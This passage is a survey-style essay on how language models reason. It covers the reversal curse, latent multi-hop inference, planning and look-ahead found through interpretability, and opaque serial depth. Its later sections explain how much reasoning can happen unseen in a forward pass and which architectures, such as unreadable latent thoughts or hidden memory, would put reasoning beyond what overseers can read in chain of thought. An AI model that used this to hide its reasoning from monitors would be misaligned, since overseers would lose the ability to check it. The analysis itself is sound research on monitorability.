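GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture says that every network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

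Experts had worked on these problems for decades without success, so AI has produced mathematical results that people had not managed to reach, regardless of how models score on a disk puzzle.

The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled. In the Apple test, one illegal move anywhere in a list of 255 meant failure. A model working on a research problem can try an idea, notice that it fails and start again, and only the final proof has to be right. The puzzles measure how long a model can go without making a mistake, while research depends more on having good ideas and recognising mistakes. A model can be far better at those than at copying out moves.

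### Retrieval or reasoning?

Kambhampati's hypothesis of "approximate retrieval" has to explain this record, which plain retrieval can't, because there was no proof of these results to retrieve. He says reasoning models absorb many examples of what the steps of an argument look like and combine similar steps into a plausible result. This works best in mathematics and programming, where proofs and code can be checked, so training can reward the attempts that succeed.

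He and Mitchell also point out that ordinary software often surrounds a model and checks its work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A model could produce thousands of plausible attempts and use such a checker to find a good one.

On this view, new proofs should mostly use known techniques and come from fields with a large literature. Plausible but false proofs should greatly outnumber correct ones. The written steps may contain errors even when the conclusion is right, as Kambhampati's lab has found in simpler tasks.

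Bubeck believes that the model behind the unit distance result reasons as a person would, and that it needed no proof checker because people don't use one either. If so, its argument should depend on each written step. Such a model should also make progress on unfamiliar problems that require the same kind of thinking, and be able to find errors in its own work.

One aspect of the unit distance result is hard to explain with the retrieval hypothesis. A long proof, like a long list of moves, will almost always contain a mistake if the process that produces it generates steps that merely look right. If nothing outside the model checked the steps, the model's own process must have distinguished good steps from bad ones, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

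No search through examples could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it is a statement about infinitely many numbers. A critic could reply that a disproof may be easier than a proof, since a single counterexample is enough and a search can sometimes find one, but that wouldn't apply to a proof of this hypothesis.

The prediction about known techniques is harder to test, because human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing methods, and a new proof made of familiar parts would fit both views. Kambhampati's view would gain support if models succeeded only when the literature already contained a closely related proof. A proof whose central idea specialists consider new would be evidence against it, and more such proofs in fields with little published work would strengthen that evidence.

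The disagreement may also become one about words. If "stitching together" includes choosing steps because they follow from each other and discarding those that don't, then approximate retrieval is a description of reasoning. The stronger form of the hypothesis, in which the model only needs to produce text that resembles an argument, seems false for the models that solved these problems. It may still be right about much of what weaker models do.

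Bubeck's view also goes further than the evidence. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone can read the chain of thought behind the unit distance result, but OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary can show that the argument makes sense to people, but not how the model found it. The rest of the evidence suggests that the models' strengths and weaknesses are very different from a person's, since a mathematician who could disprove Erdős's conjecture would rarely need reminding that a maze is 30 squares wide.

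### How much of this reasoning is in writing?

The unit distance result came with a long written chain of thought, so it is evidence of superiority more than of hidden reasoning. Whether the written steps drive the answers is a separate question, but two experiments from 2026 suggest how much models can depend on having them.

One involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules by trying things. At least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 settled confidently on a wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but did not stick with it. In a game about mirror images, it identified the mirroring, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

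OpenAI traced part of the trouble to the test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

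The score measures how efficiently a player uses its actions compared with people, so 38% does not mean that the model solved 38% of the games. OpenAI also made both changes together, and one of them restored information about the game itself. Still, the model could always see its recent moves and some brief notes, and it did much worse when it had to work out its theory of the game again at every turn. If it had done most of its reasoning in its activations and could quickly reconstruct whatever it needed there, losing the text should have mattered less.

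The other experiment removed the written reasoning. Davis and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to give the completed Sudoku grid straight away. The model solved 99% of grids with one random blank, 56% with 16 blanks and 9% with 32. It solved none of the 256 hard Sudokus, which have about 56 blanks and require long chains of deduction.

Their own network had about a thousandth as many parameters and solved 99.999% of the hard Sudokus, also without writing words. It can pass its activations through the same few layers 16 times before making a deduction, then repeat the process on the updated grid. With only one pass instead of 16, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%. So a network can carry out long chains of deduction without language, but this one needed an architecture that let it take many steps in sequence. An ordinary language model can do that only by writing tokens.

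## What does the reversal curse show about how models store facts?

To answer many questions, a model has to recall facts from its training. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on such a sentence may be unable to answer that question, a failure they named the "reversal curse".

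### Invented people, described in one order

In their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on sentences about invented people, so that the answers could not have been in its earlier training data. One of these people was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The sentences always gave the name before the description for 30 people, and the description before the name for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked the model about each person in new wordings.

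| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model can get an answer wrong and still have learned something, so the researchers also measured how likely GPT-3 was to produce the right name. If it had learned even a weak link from the film to its director, "Daphne Barrington" should have been more likely than another name from the training sentences. But in 11 of 12 training runs, with models of four sizes, the right name was on average slightly less likely than a random one, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

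The effect persisted when Berglund and colleagues used larger models and models from another family, increased the data to 40,000 sentences, and included other people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama models on instructions. Models trained on "Answer *this question* with *this answer*" later gave the right answer over 80% of the time, but models trained on "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*" did so less than 7% of the time.

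Each invented description was meant to fit only one person, so the results can't be explained by the fact that "A is B" often doesn't mean that B is A, as in "an apple is red". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that separated word order from the meaning of inverse relations, such as parent and child. It attributes the failure to word order rather than to a poor understanding of the relations.

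The most important control put the fact in the prompt. When the prompt contained "A is B" and three worked examples, GPT-3 answered the reverse question almost perfectly. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, got at least 97% right. The models could reverse a statement in the prompt, but training on the statement did not store the reverse in their weights.

### Tom Cruise's mother

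Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

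GPT-4 had already named the parent in all of those pairs, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, although choosing pairs this way also exaggerates it somewhat. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. The likely explanation is that people write about the parents of celebrities far more often than about the celebrity children of unknown parents. GPT-4's later training may also have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

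### Why training leaves out the reverse

A printed phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name, but to find a name from a number you have to read the whole book. Next-token training seems to build something similar. Take the sentence about Daphne Barrington, and call her name $A$ and the description $B$. The model's loss on the sentence is

$$-\ln p(A) - \ln p(B \mid A)$$

Training therefore makes the name more likely at the start of a sentence and the description more likely after the name. The reverse question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, which is not in the formula. The name has already appeared when the model reaches the film's title, so the model never has to predict the name from the title.

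In principle, the adjustment that links the film to Daphne Barrington could also link Daphne Barrington to the film. But Berglund and colleagues point out that the adjustment depends only on the prediction the model has just made, not on questions it may have to answer later.

Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's answers. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order, which seemed to help only by making the words of the answer more likely in general. Likewise, English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations influenced translation into Mandarin much more than pairs in the opposite order did.

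### A table with an empty corner

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) proves that a simple one-layer model does not learn the reverse of the facts it is trained on. The model gives equal attention to the name and the relation in a question such as "Alice's husband is". It stores what it learns about names in what amounts to a table, with one weight for each combination of a name in the question and a possible answer.

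Many tables would fit the same training facts. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends in this setting towards the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*. This is a measure of size (the sum of the table's singular values) that is low when the rows repeat the same pattern. A stripped-down version with one couple, and a weight of 1 for whatever the training teaches, shows the idea. If the model trains only on "Alice's husband is Bob", the table is:

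| Name in the question | Weight for answering "Alice" | Weight for answering "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | $x$ | 0 |

The reverse fact would be stored in $x$. The nuclear norm of this table is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so training leaves $x$ at zero. With many couples, the model gives every possible wife a weight of zero when asked who Bob's wife is, so it can only guess.

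Ma and colleagues then add an "identity bridge", which consists of sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change the table:

| Name in the question | Weight for answering "Alice" | Weight for answering "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | $x$ | 1 |

For values of $x$ up to 1, the nuclear norm is now

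$$\sqrt{4 + (1 - x)^2}$$

It is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and falls to 2 when $x = 1$, where the two rows are identical. The simplest table that fits the training facts therefore contains the reverse fact as well. Bob's row supports "Alice" and "Bob" equally, and the word "wife" in the question makes "Alice" the preferred answer. This last step relies on the proof's assumption that "wife" has exactly the opposite effect to "husband".

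The remedy works less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 100 invented couples. It got about 0% of the reverse questions right with the forward facts alone and about 50% with the identity bridge. Accuracy was much lower for longer names, falling from nearly 100% when the "names" were numbers that fit in one token to 10% for names of three tokens.

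The wording mattered too. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, and the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The theorem explains well why the reverse is missing by default, but the experiments suggest that a large model has further difficulties it leaves out.

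### Giving the model both directions

The simplest remedy is to train the model on text in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposes training on reversed copies of the text as if they were in another language. Reversing the words while keeping names intact, or reversing the order of randomly chosen segments, reduced the problem and in some cases eliminated it. In the controlled study from January 2026, a model trained on facts in both orders was almost equally accurate in both directions.

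Ordinary text already does some of this, since useful facts tend to appear many times and in different orders. *RECALL* (2025) describes how a phrase that recurs in the training text can also help by linking a later passage back to an earlier one. If the title of the film appears again just before its director's name, for instance, a model that only predicts forwards can still get from the film to the director. This probably hides the curse for well-known facts and leaves it visible for obscure ones, such as the children of Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

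Other remedies train the model to fill in gaps. BERT, for example, learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The reversal curse is much weaker in *masked diffusion models*, which also learn to restore hidden words. They write by starting with a fully masked text and filling it in over several rounds.

If a masked diffusion model's training hides the first word of "Power is knowledge", the model has to predict "power" from "knowledge", which is the direction that next-token training neglects. But Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, noticed that this doesn't fully explain why these models suffer less from the reversal curse. The model has practised filling the blank in "___ is knowledge", whereas the reverse question is "Knowledge is ___", and it isn't clear why the practice should carry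 over when the blank is on the other side.

They worked out an answer for a model with one layer. The support that the word $B$ at position $j$ gives to the answer $A$ at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly $B$ suggests $A$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much attention the blank gives to $B$'s position. In models that encode only relative positions, word order affects the attention but not $Y_{A,B}$. Practice on "___ is knowledge" increases the stored link from "knowledge" to "power", and the question "Knowledge is ___" can use the same link as long as the blank still attends to "knowledge".

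Jeon and colleagues trained small models on pairs of letters in one order only. The masked model got between 34% and 56% of the reverse questions right, depending on sequence length, and a next-token model got none right. They then changed how the masked model encoded positions, which is a better test of the explanation. Reverse accuracy fell to 12% on ten-token sequences with a method that makes the stored link depend on position, and rose to nearly 100% with one that keeps the link fixed and disturbs the attention very little. Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts in one order also made the right reverse answers steadily more probable, though still less probable than the forward ones.

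### One fact or two entries?

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, or it might store it separately for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for this difference inside models in which training to fill in masked text had removed the reversal curse. They used BERT-style models and ordinary next-token models trained to restore a sentence from a masked copy. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared in only one.

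| Test material | BERT-style model | Next-token model with masking | Either model, if $A$ was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models with ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% throughout. The last column shows that even a model that sees words on both sides never learns to produce $A$ from $B$ unless it has to predict $A$ during training. This holds even when it has seen thousands of other facts in both directions. The identity bridge is consistent with this, because the model has to predict Alice's name in "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice".

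Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's activations when it answers the forward and reverse questions about the same fact. If the model had a single representation of the fact, these activations should be closer to each other than to those for other facts, but they were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In the next-token models with masking, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mostly confused this step with a step to another fact about the same subject.

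They conclude that the models had probably stored each direction as a separate entry, like a second phone book sorted by number. Their analysis of distances covered only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two entries may still be linked in a more complicated way. Their conclusion is compatible with the "shared" link that Jeon and colleagues describe, because that link always runs from $B$ to $A$, wherever the blank is, and the link from $A$ to $B$ is a different entry. Both studies therefore suggest that gap-filling produces two entries from one sentence rather than one entry that works both ways.

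*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives some reason to think that the curse is not an unavoidable result of a language model's basic design. Wang and Sun trained standard next-token models on facts in which each person and relation was a single symbol with its own representation. After seeing many facts in both directions, the models could reverse new ones. Their average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 would mean it always ranked second.

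The problem appeared when the entities had names of several tokens. Wang and Sun conjecture that a model forms one representation of Tom Smith when it reads his name and a different one when it is about to write the name, and does not connect the two. They also think that similar names interfere with each other during learning. This agrees with the results for the identity bridge, which worked almost perfectly for one-token names and badly for three-token names.

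### Do leading models still have the problem?

The best recent evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the article up to the point where the answer appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about the stored facts without the article, both in the order of the original text and in reverse. For example, if an article said that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question would ask which band played its first gig there.

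When GPT-5 had to answer immediately, it got 82.9% of the direct questions right and 74% of the reverse ones. Every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. The effect persists in recent models, but it is much smaller than in the 2023 experiments. Facts from Wikipedia often appear elsewhere on the web in other orders, so the smaller effect doesn't show that newer models learn better from seeing a fact in a single order. The study did not include GPT-6 or the latest Claude models.

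When GPT-5 could think before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were also no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models connect the two halves of a fact in both directions, and that the difficulty is in recall.

The multiple-choice results do not quite establish that. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played, which requires only the forward entry. Thinking may help in a similar way, since a model could list several bands from Manchester and check each one. Calderon and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that thinking helps the model find an entry it already has. Either way, GPT-5 recovered most of the missing answers by generating more text, not within the few forward passes of an immediate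 answer.

### Is human memory any different?

Many people took the reversal curse as a sign that language models are shallow. Anyone with a single concept of Daphne Barrington that includes the film she directed should be able to name her when given the film, without being taught that separately. But training made GPT-3 no more likely to give the right name, and the larger versions did no better than the small ones. If models routinely worked out the consequences of what they learn, this one would be among the easiest.

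Human memory is directional too. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and few who know the name of Tom Cruise's mother would think of him at once on hearing the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it harder to recall lists in reverse. Some psychologists think that forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms. In *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory*, participants learned groups of three unrelated words and later had to recall them forwards from the first word or backwards from the last. The researchers concluded that sleep reinforces the original order.

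But people's accuracy does not drop to zero when the order is reversed, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human ordering effect as stark as the one they had found. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, people learned to match items in one order and later saw trials with the order reversed. They did worse on reversed trials where the correct match conflicted with what they had learned than on trials without a conflict, which suggests that they had formed the backward association without being trained on it. A one-second gap between the two items did not remove the effect.

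The comparison with people is also inexact. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film briefly has the whole sentence in mind and can think about the film and its director in either order. The closest equivalent for a model is a sentence in its prompt, and GPT-3 reversed facts almost perfectly when they were presented that way. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights without giving the model a similar chance to reflect on the sentence. A model that wrote out the implications of each new fact and then trained on them would be closer to a person studying for an exam.

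The reversal curse is good evidence about storage but only indirect evidence about reasoning. It counts strongly against the idea that a model draws even simple conclusions from each sentence during training and stores them for later. It also suggests that GPT-4 could not silently search its memory for a celebrity by their mother's name. But a model that fails to retrieve some of its stored facts could still reason well about the ones it does retrieve.

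### Facts scattered across training documents

A model can also learn conclusions from training that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and an unknown place labelled, for example, "City 50337". One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so each statement revealed little about the location, but together they implied that the place was Paris.

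The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Averaged across five such places, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also often identify what people eat there, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks required different kinds of inference. Models that saw only the results of individual coin flips gave some indication of how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could identify which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave. Models that saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed rule, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6, could often write the rule as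 a line of code (here, divide by 3 and round down).

The models could also work out the input of such a rule from its output, although they had only seen the input first in training. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not prevent this because the rules were simple functions, not arbitrary links between new names, and because the models had already learned how to invert a function in their earlier training. A model that has learned "add 14" does not need to store a second entry for every pair of numbers, whereas arbitrary facts, such as who directed which film, have to be stored one by one.

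The Paris result was probably easier to get than it looks, for a related reason. "City 50337" appeared in every training prompt and in the test question, so the model could go from the label to facts about the city, as it had in training. If training gradually gave the label a representation like that of Paris, the model would gain access to everything it already knew about Paris at once. The same process would not help the model produce a name from a description.

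When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without written reasoning, it did worse on every task and essentially failed to identify the cities. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where models can use a fact in reverse if it is in the prompt but not if they learned it in training. The result also suggests that the model inferred the cities gradually during training, over thousands of small adjustments to its weights, rather than working out the answer from remembered distances when asked about City 50337.

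Later studies extended these findings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure, and that one trained to give 19th-century names for birds also behaved in other ways as if it were in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples, and cites evidence that they absorb more from sources that have proved reliable.

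These results are some of the best evidence for hidden inference of any kind, since neither the training data nor the model's output contains the intermediate steps. The inferences were far from superhuman. GPT-3.5 often failed on more complicated rules, and anyone with a map and a ruler could find Paris from a few of the distances. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models. The inference also took place mostly during training, so the results reveal little about how many recalled facts a model can combine in a single forward pass.

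## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", you need to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model whose addition Anthropic traced, answers "Austin" straight away. It might be combining the two facts or reproducing a similar sentence from its training text.

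Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both intermediate reasoning and a shortcut when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct association between the question and the answer operates alongside this path.

They then changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Haiku answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the Texas step helps determine what Haiku says.

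Haiku can also use an intermediate result in arithmetic. When it is given (4 + 5) * 3, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme.

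When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the earlier words of the line to lead up to "habit". Replacing both candidate words with "green" affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" there, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the "green" version ended with a meadow's "verdant green".

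The text does not show this planning, because Haiku never writes down the candidates it is choosing between. But the plan covers a single line, and people who write rhymes do the same thing.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries sequences of moves. Without the search, the network chooses a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the site Lichess. The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it has one input position for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each token.

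*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested whether a chess-playing network considers future moves. The test used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, information stored at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

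The researchers altered one detail of each position, choosing changes that affected Leela but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activation for a single square from its run on the altered position into its run on the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

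One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. A follow-up study, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly with the position.

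Critics object that stored patterns several moves long could produce the same results. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check tends to win in certain kinds of position, without working out the moves in between. Such a pattern would also involve h4, so changing h4 would still matter. The choice of puzzles partly supports this objection. In 83% of them, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before the researchers filtered the puzzles. The results were weaker for the other 17%.

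In the online discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one participant replied that the two lie on a continuous spectrum. A player at one extreme relies only on simple search, and its success depends only on how many moves it has to consider. People don't play like that either. The other side answered that part of the spectrum is still clearly pattern recognition. Testing unusual positions is probably the best way to make progress, because stored patterns should fail there sooner than a general method of looking ahead.

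Jenner and colleagues do not claim to know the network's exact algorithm, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Leela's training also encourages look-ahead unusually directly because, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the network is trained to match the results of a search. The findings are therefore better evidence of what a 15-layer network can do than of what language models learn from text.

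### How long a chain fits in one forward pass?

A few moves of look-ahead fit within 15 layers, but a much longer chain might not. The number of layers is a crude measure of the limit because some layers do more successive work than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a network down into smaller units: operations that combine two numbers, such as addition and multiplication, and simple functions of one number. The depth of the resulting circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output.

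Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the definition takes the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, and $P$ is a path through $C$. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function.

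*Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth of computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The multiplications in a layer can all happen at once, so they count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because you can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

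| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **9** |

They did the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest text each model accepts, the depth is at most 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The length of the text makes little difference. For the largest model and a text of $T$ tokens, the bound is

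$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

which gives 11,522 for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072.

These are upper limits because the researchers measured one circuit that performs the task, and a shallower one may exist. Finding the shallowest one is probably intractable for a network of this size. A trained model may also use much less depth than its design allows.

A depth of 11,662 allows far fewer than 11,662 inferences in a row. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps and produces a single number, so an inference such as "Dallas is in Texas" must take a great many. Nobody knows how many, so it is hard to use the bound to make predictions about any particular question. Complexity theory still gives a reason to expect some limit. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems, including one standard form of planning, can be solved by a computer in a reasonable number of steps but not by any shallow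 circuit.

### Designs that would lift the limit

The limit applies to ordinary transformers, but other designs could allow much longer hidden chains. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens, $D$ is the length of the list of numbers at each position, and $T_{cot}$ is the number of unreadable intermediate thoughts.

| Design | How the upper limit on opaque serial depth grows |
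|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with unreadable thoughts | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit in terms of these quantities |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from each position to the next, so a chain of steps can run along the text as well as up through the layers. The small Sudoku solver that Davis and colleagues built instead gets its longer chains by reusing its layers.

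In a design with unreadable thoughts, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. A thousand such thoughts would raise the bound for the largest Gemma model from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a related approach in which a model reasons in special abstract tokens instead of natural language.

These calculations depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the intermediate text alone. They think current chains of thought are probably still quite readable, but that much more reinforcement learning could change this. If it did, an ordinary transformer would have far greater opaque serial depth without any change to its architecture.

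### Three minutes of human time

Serial depth describes how much reasoning could fit in a forward pass, but researchers can also measure how much models actually do. The *no-CoT time horizon* is how long people need for tasks that a model solves half of the time without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (June 2026) used 43 benchmarks to estimate that GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes and that horizons double roughly every year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach an hour in a little over four years.

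The three minutes are the person's time, not the model's, so the result depends on estimates of how long people take. If people needed twice as long for every task, the horizon would be six minutes, but it would grow at the same rate. Memorisation is a more serious worry, because if a question appeared in the training data, the model can recall an answer that takes a person several minutes to work out, which would make its horizon look longer than it is.

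Randomly generated problems largely avoid this. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 models for immediate answers to arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, and 99.8% of expressions with five to seven nested operations. The earlier GPT-5.2 got only 33% and 23%. The researchers wrote the start of the reply for most of the other models but could not do so for these two, so the two models' scores may be affected by which replies counted as immediate answers.

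Hardly anyone could work out 4,827 × 3,916 in their head in a few seconds, so GPT-5.5 is superhuman at this task. But the task suits a forward pass because it breaks down into 16 independent products of single digits, which a wide network can compute all at once and combine in a few stages. In the nested expressions, each step does depend on the one before, but there are only five to seven steps.

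A model that has to answer immediately doesn't have enough layers to work through a problem with thousands of dependent steps. To find out what an unfamiliar computer program will do, for example, you may have to follow it one step at a time, which a person with paper can do for hours. Within one pass, a model can therefore be far faster than any person and consider far more at once, but still be weak at long dependent reasoning. Its speed at multiplication is weak evidence of how well it could carry out a long plan in its activations.

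### Two facts and no notes

Even two-step reasoning can fail when a model has to recall both facts from its training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. For instance, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

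The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they could usually answer the combined question if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps they did no better than chance, even though their training included the combined question and its answer for 450 other couples.

The models may have failed because of the order in which their layers store facts. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have got about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in its later ones, but it still failed.

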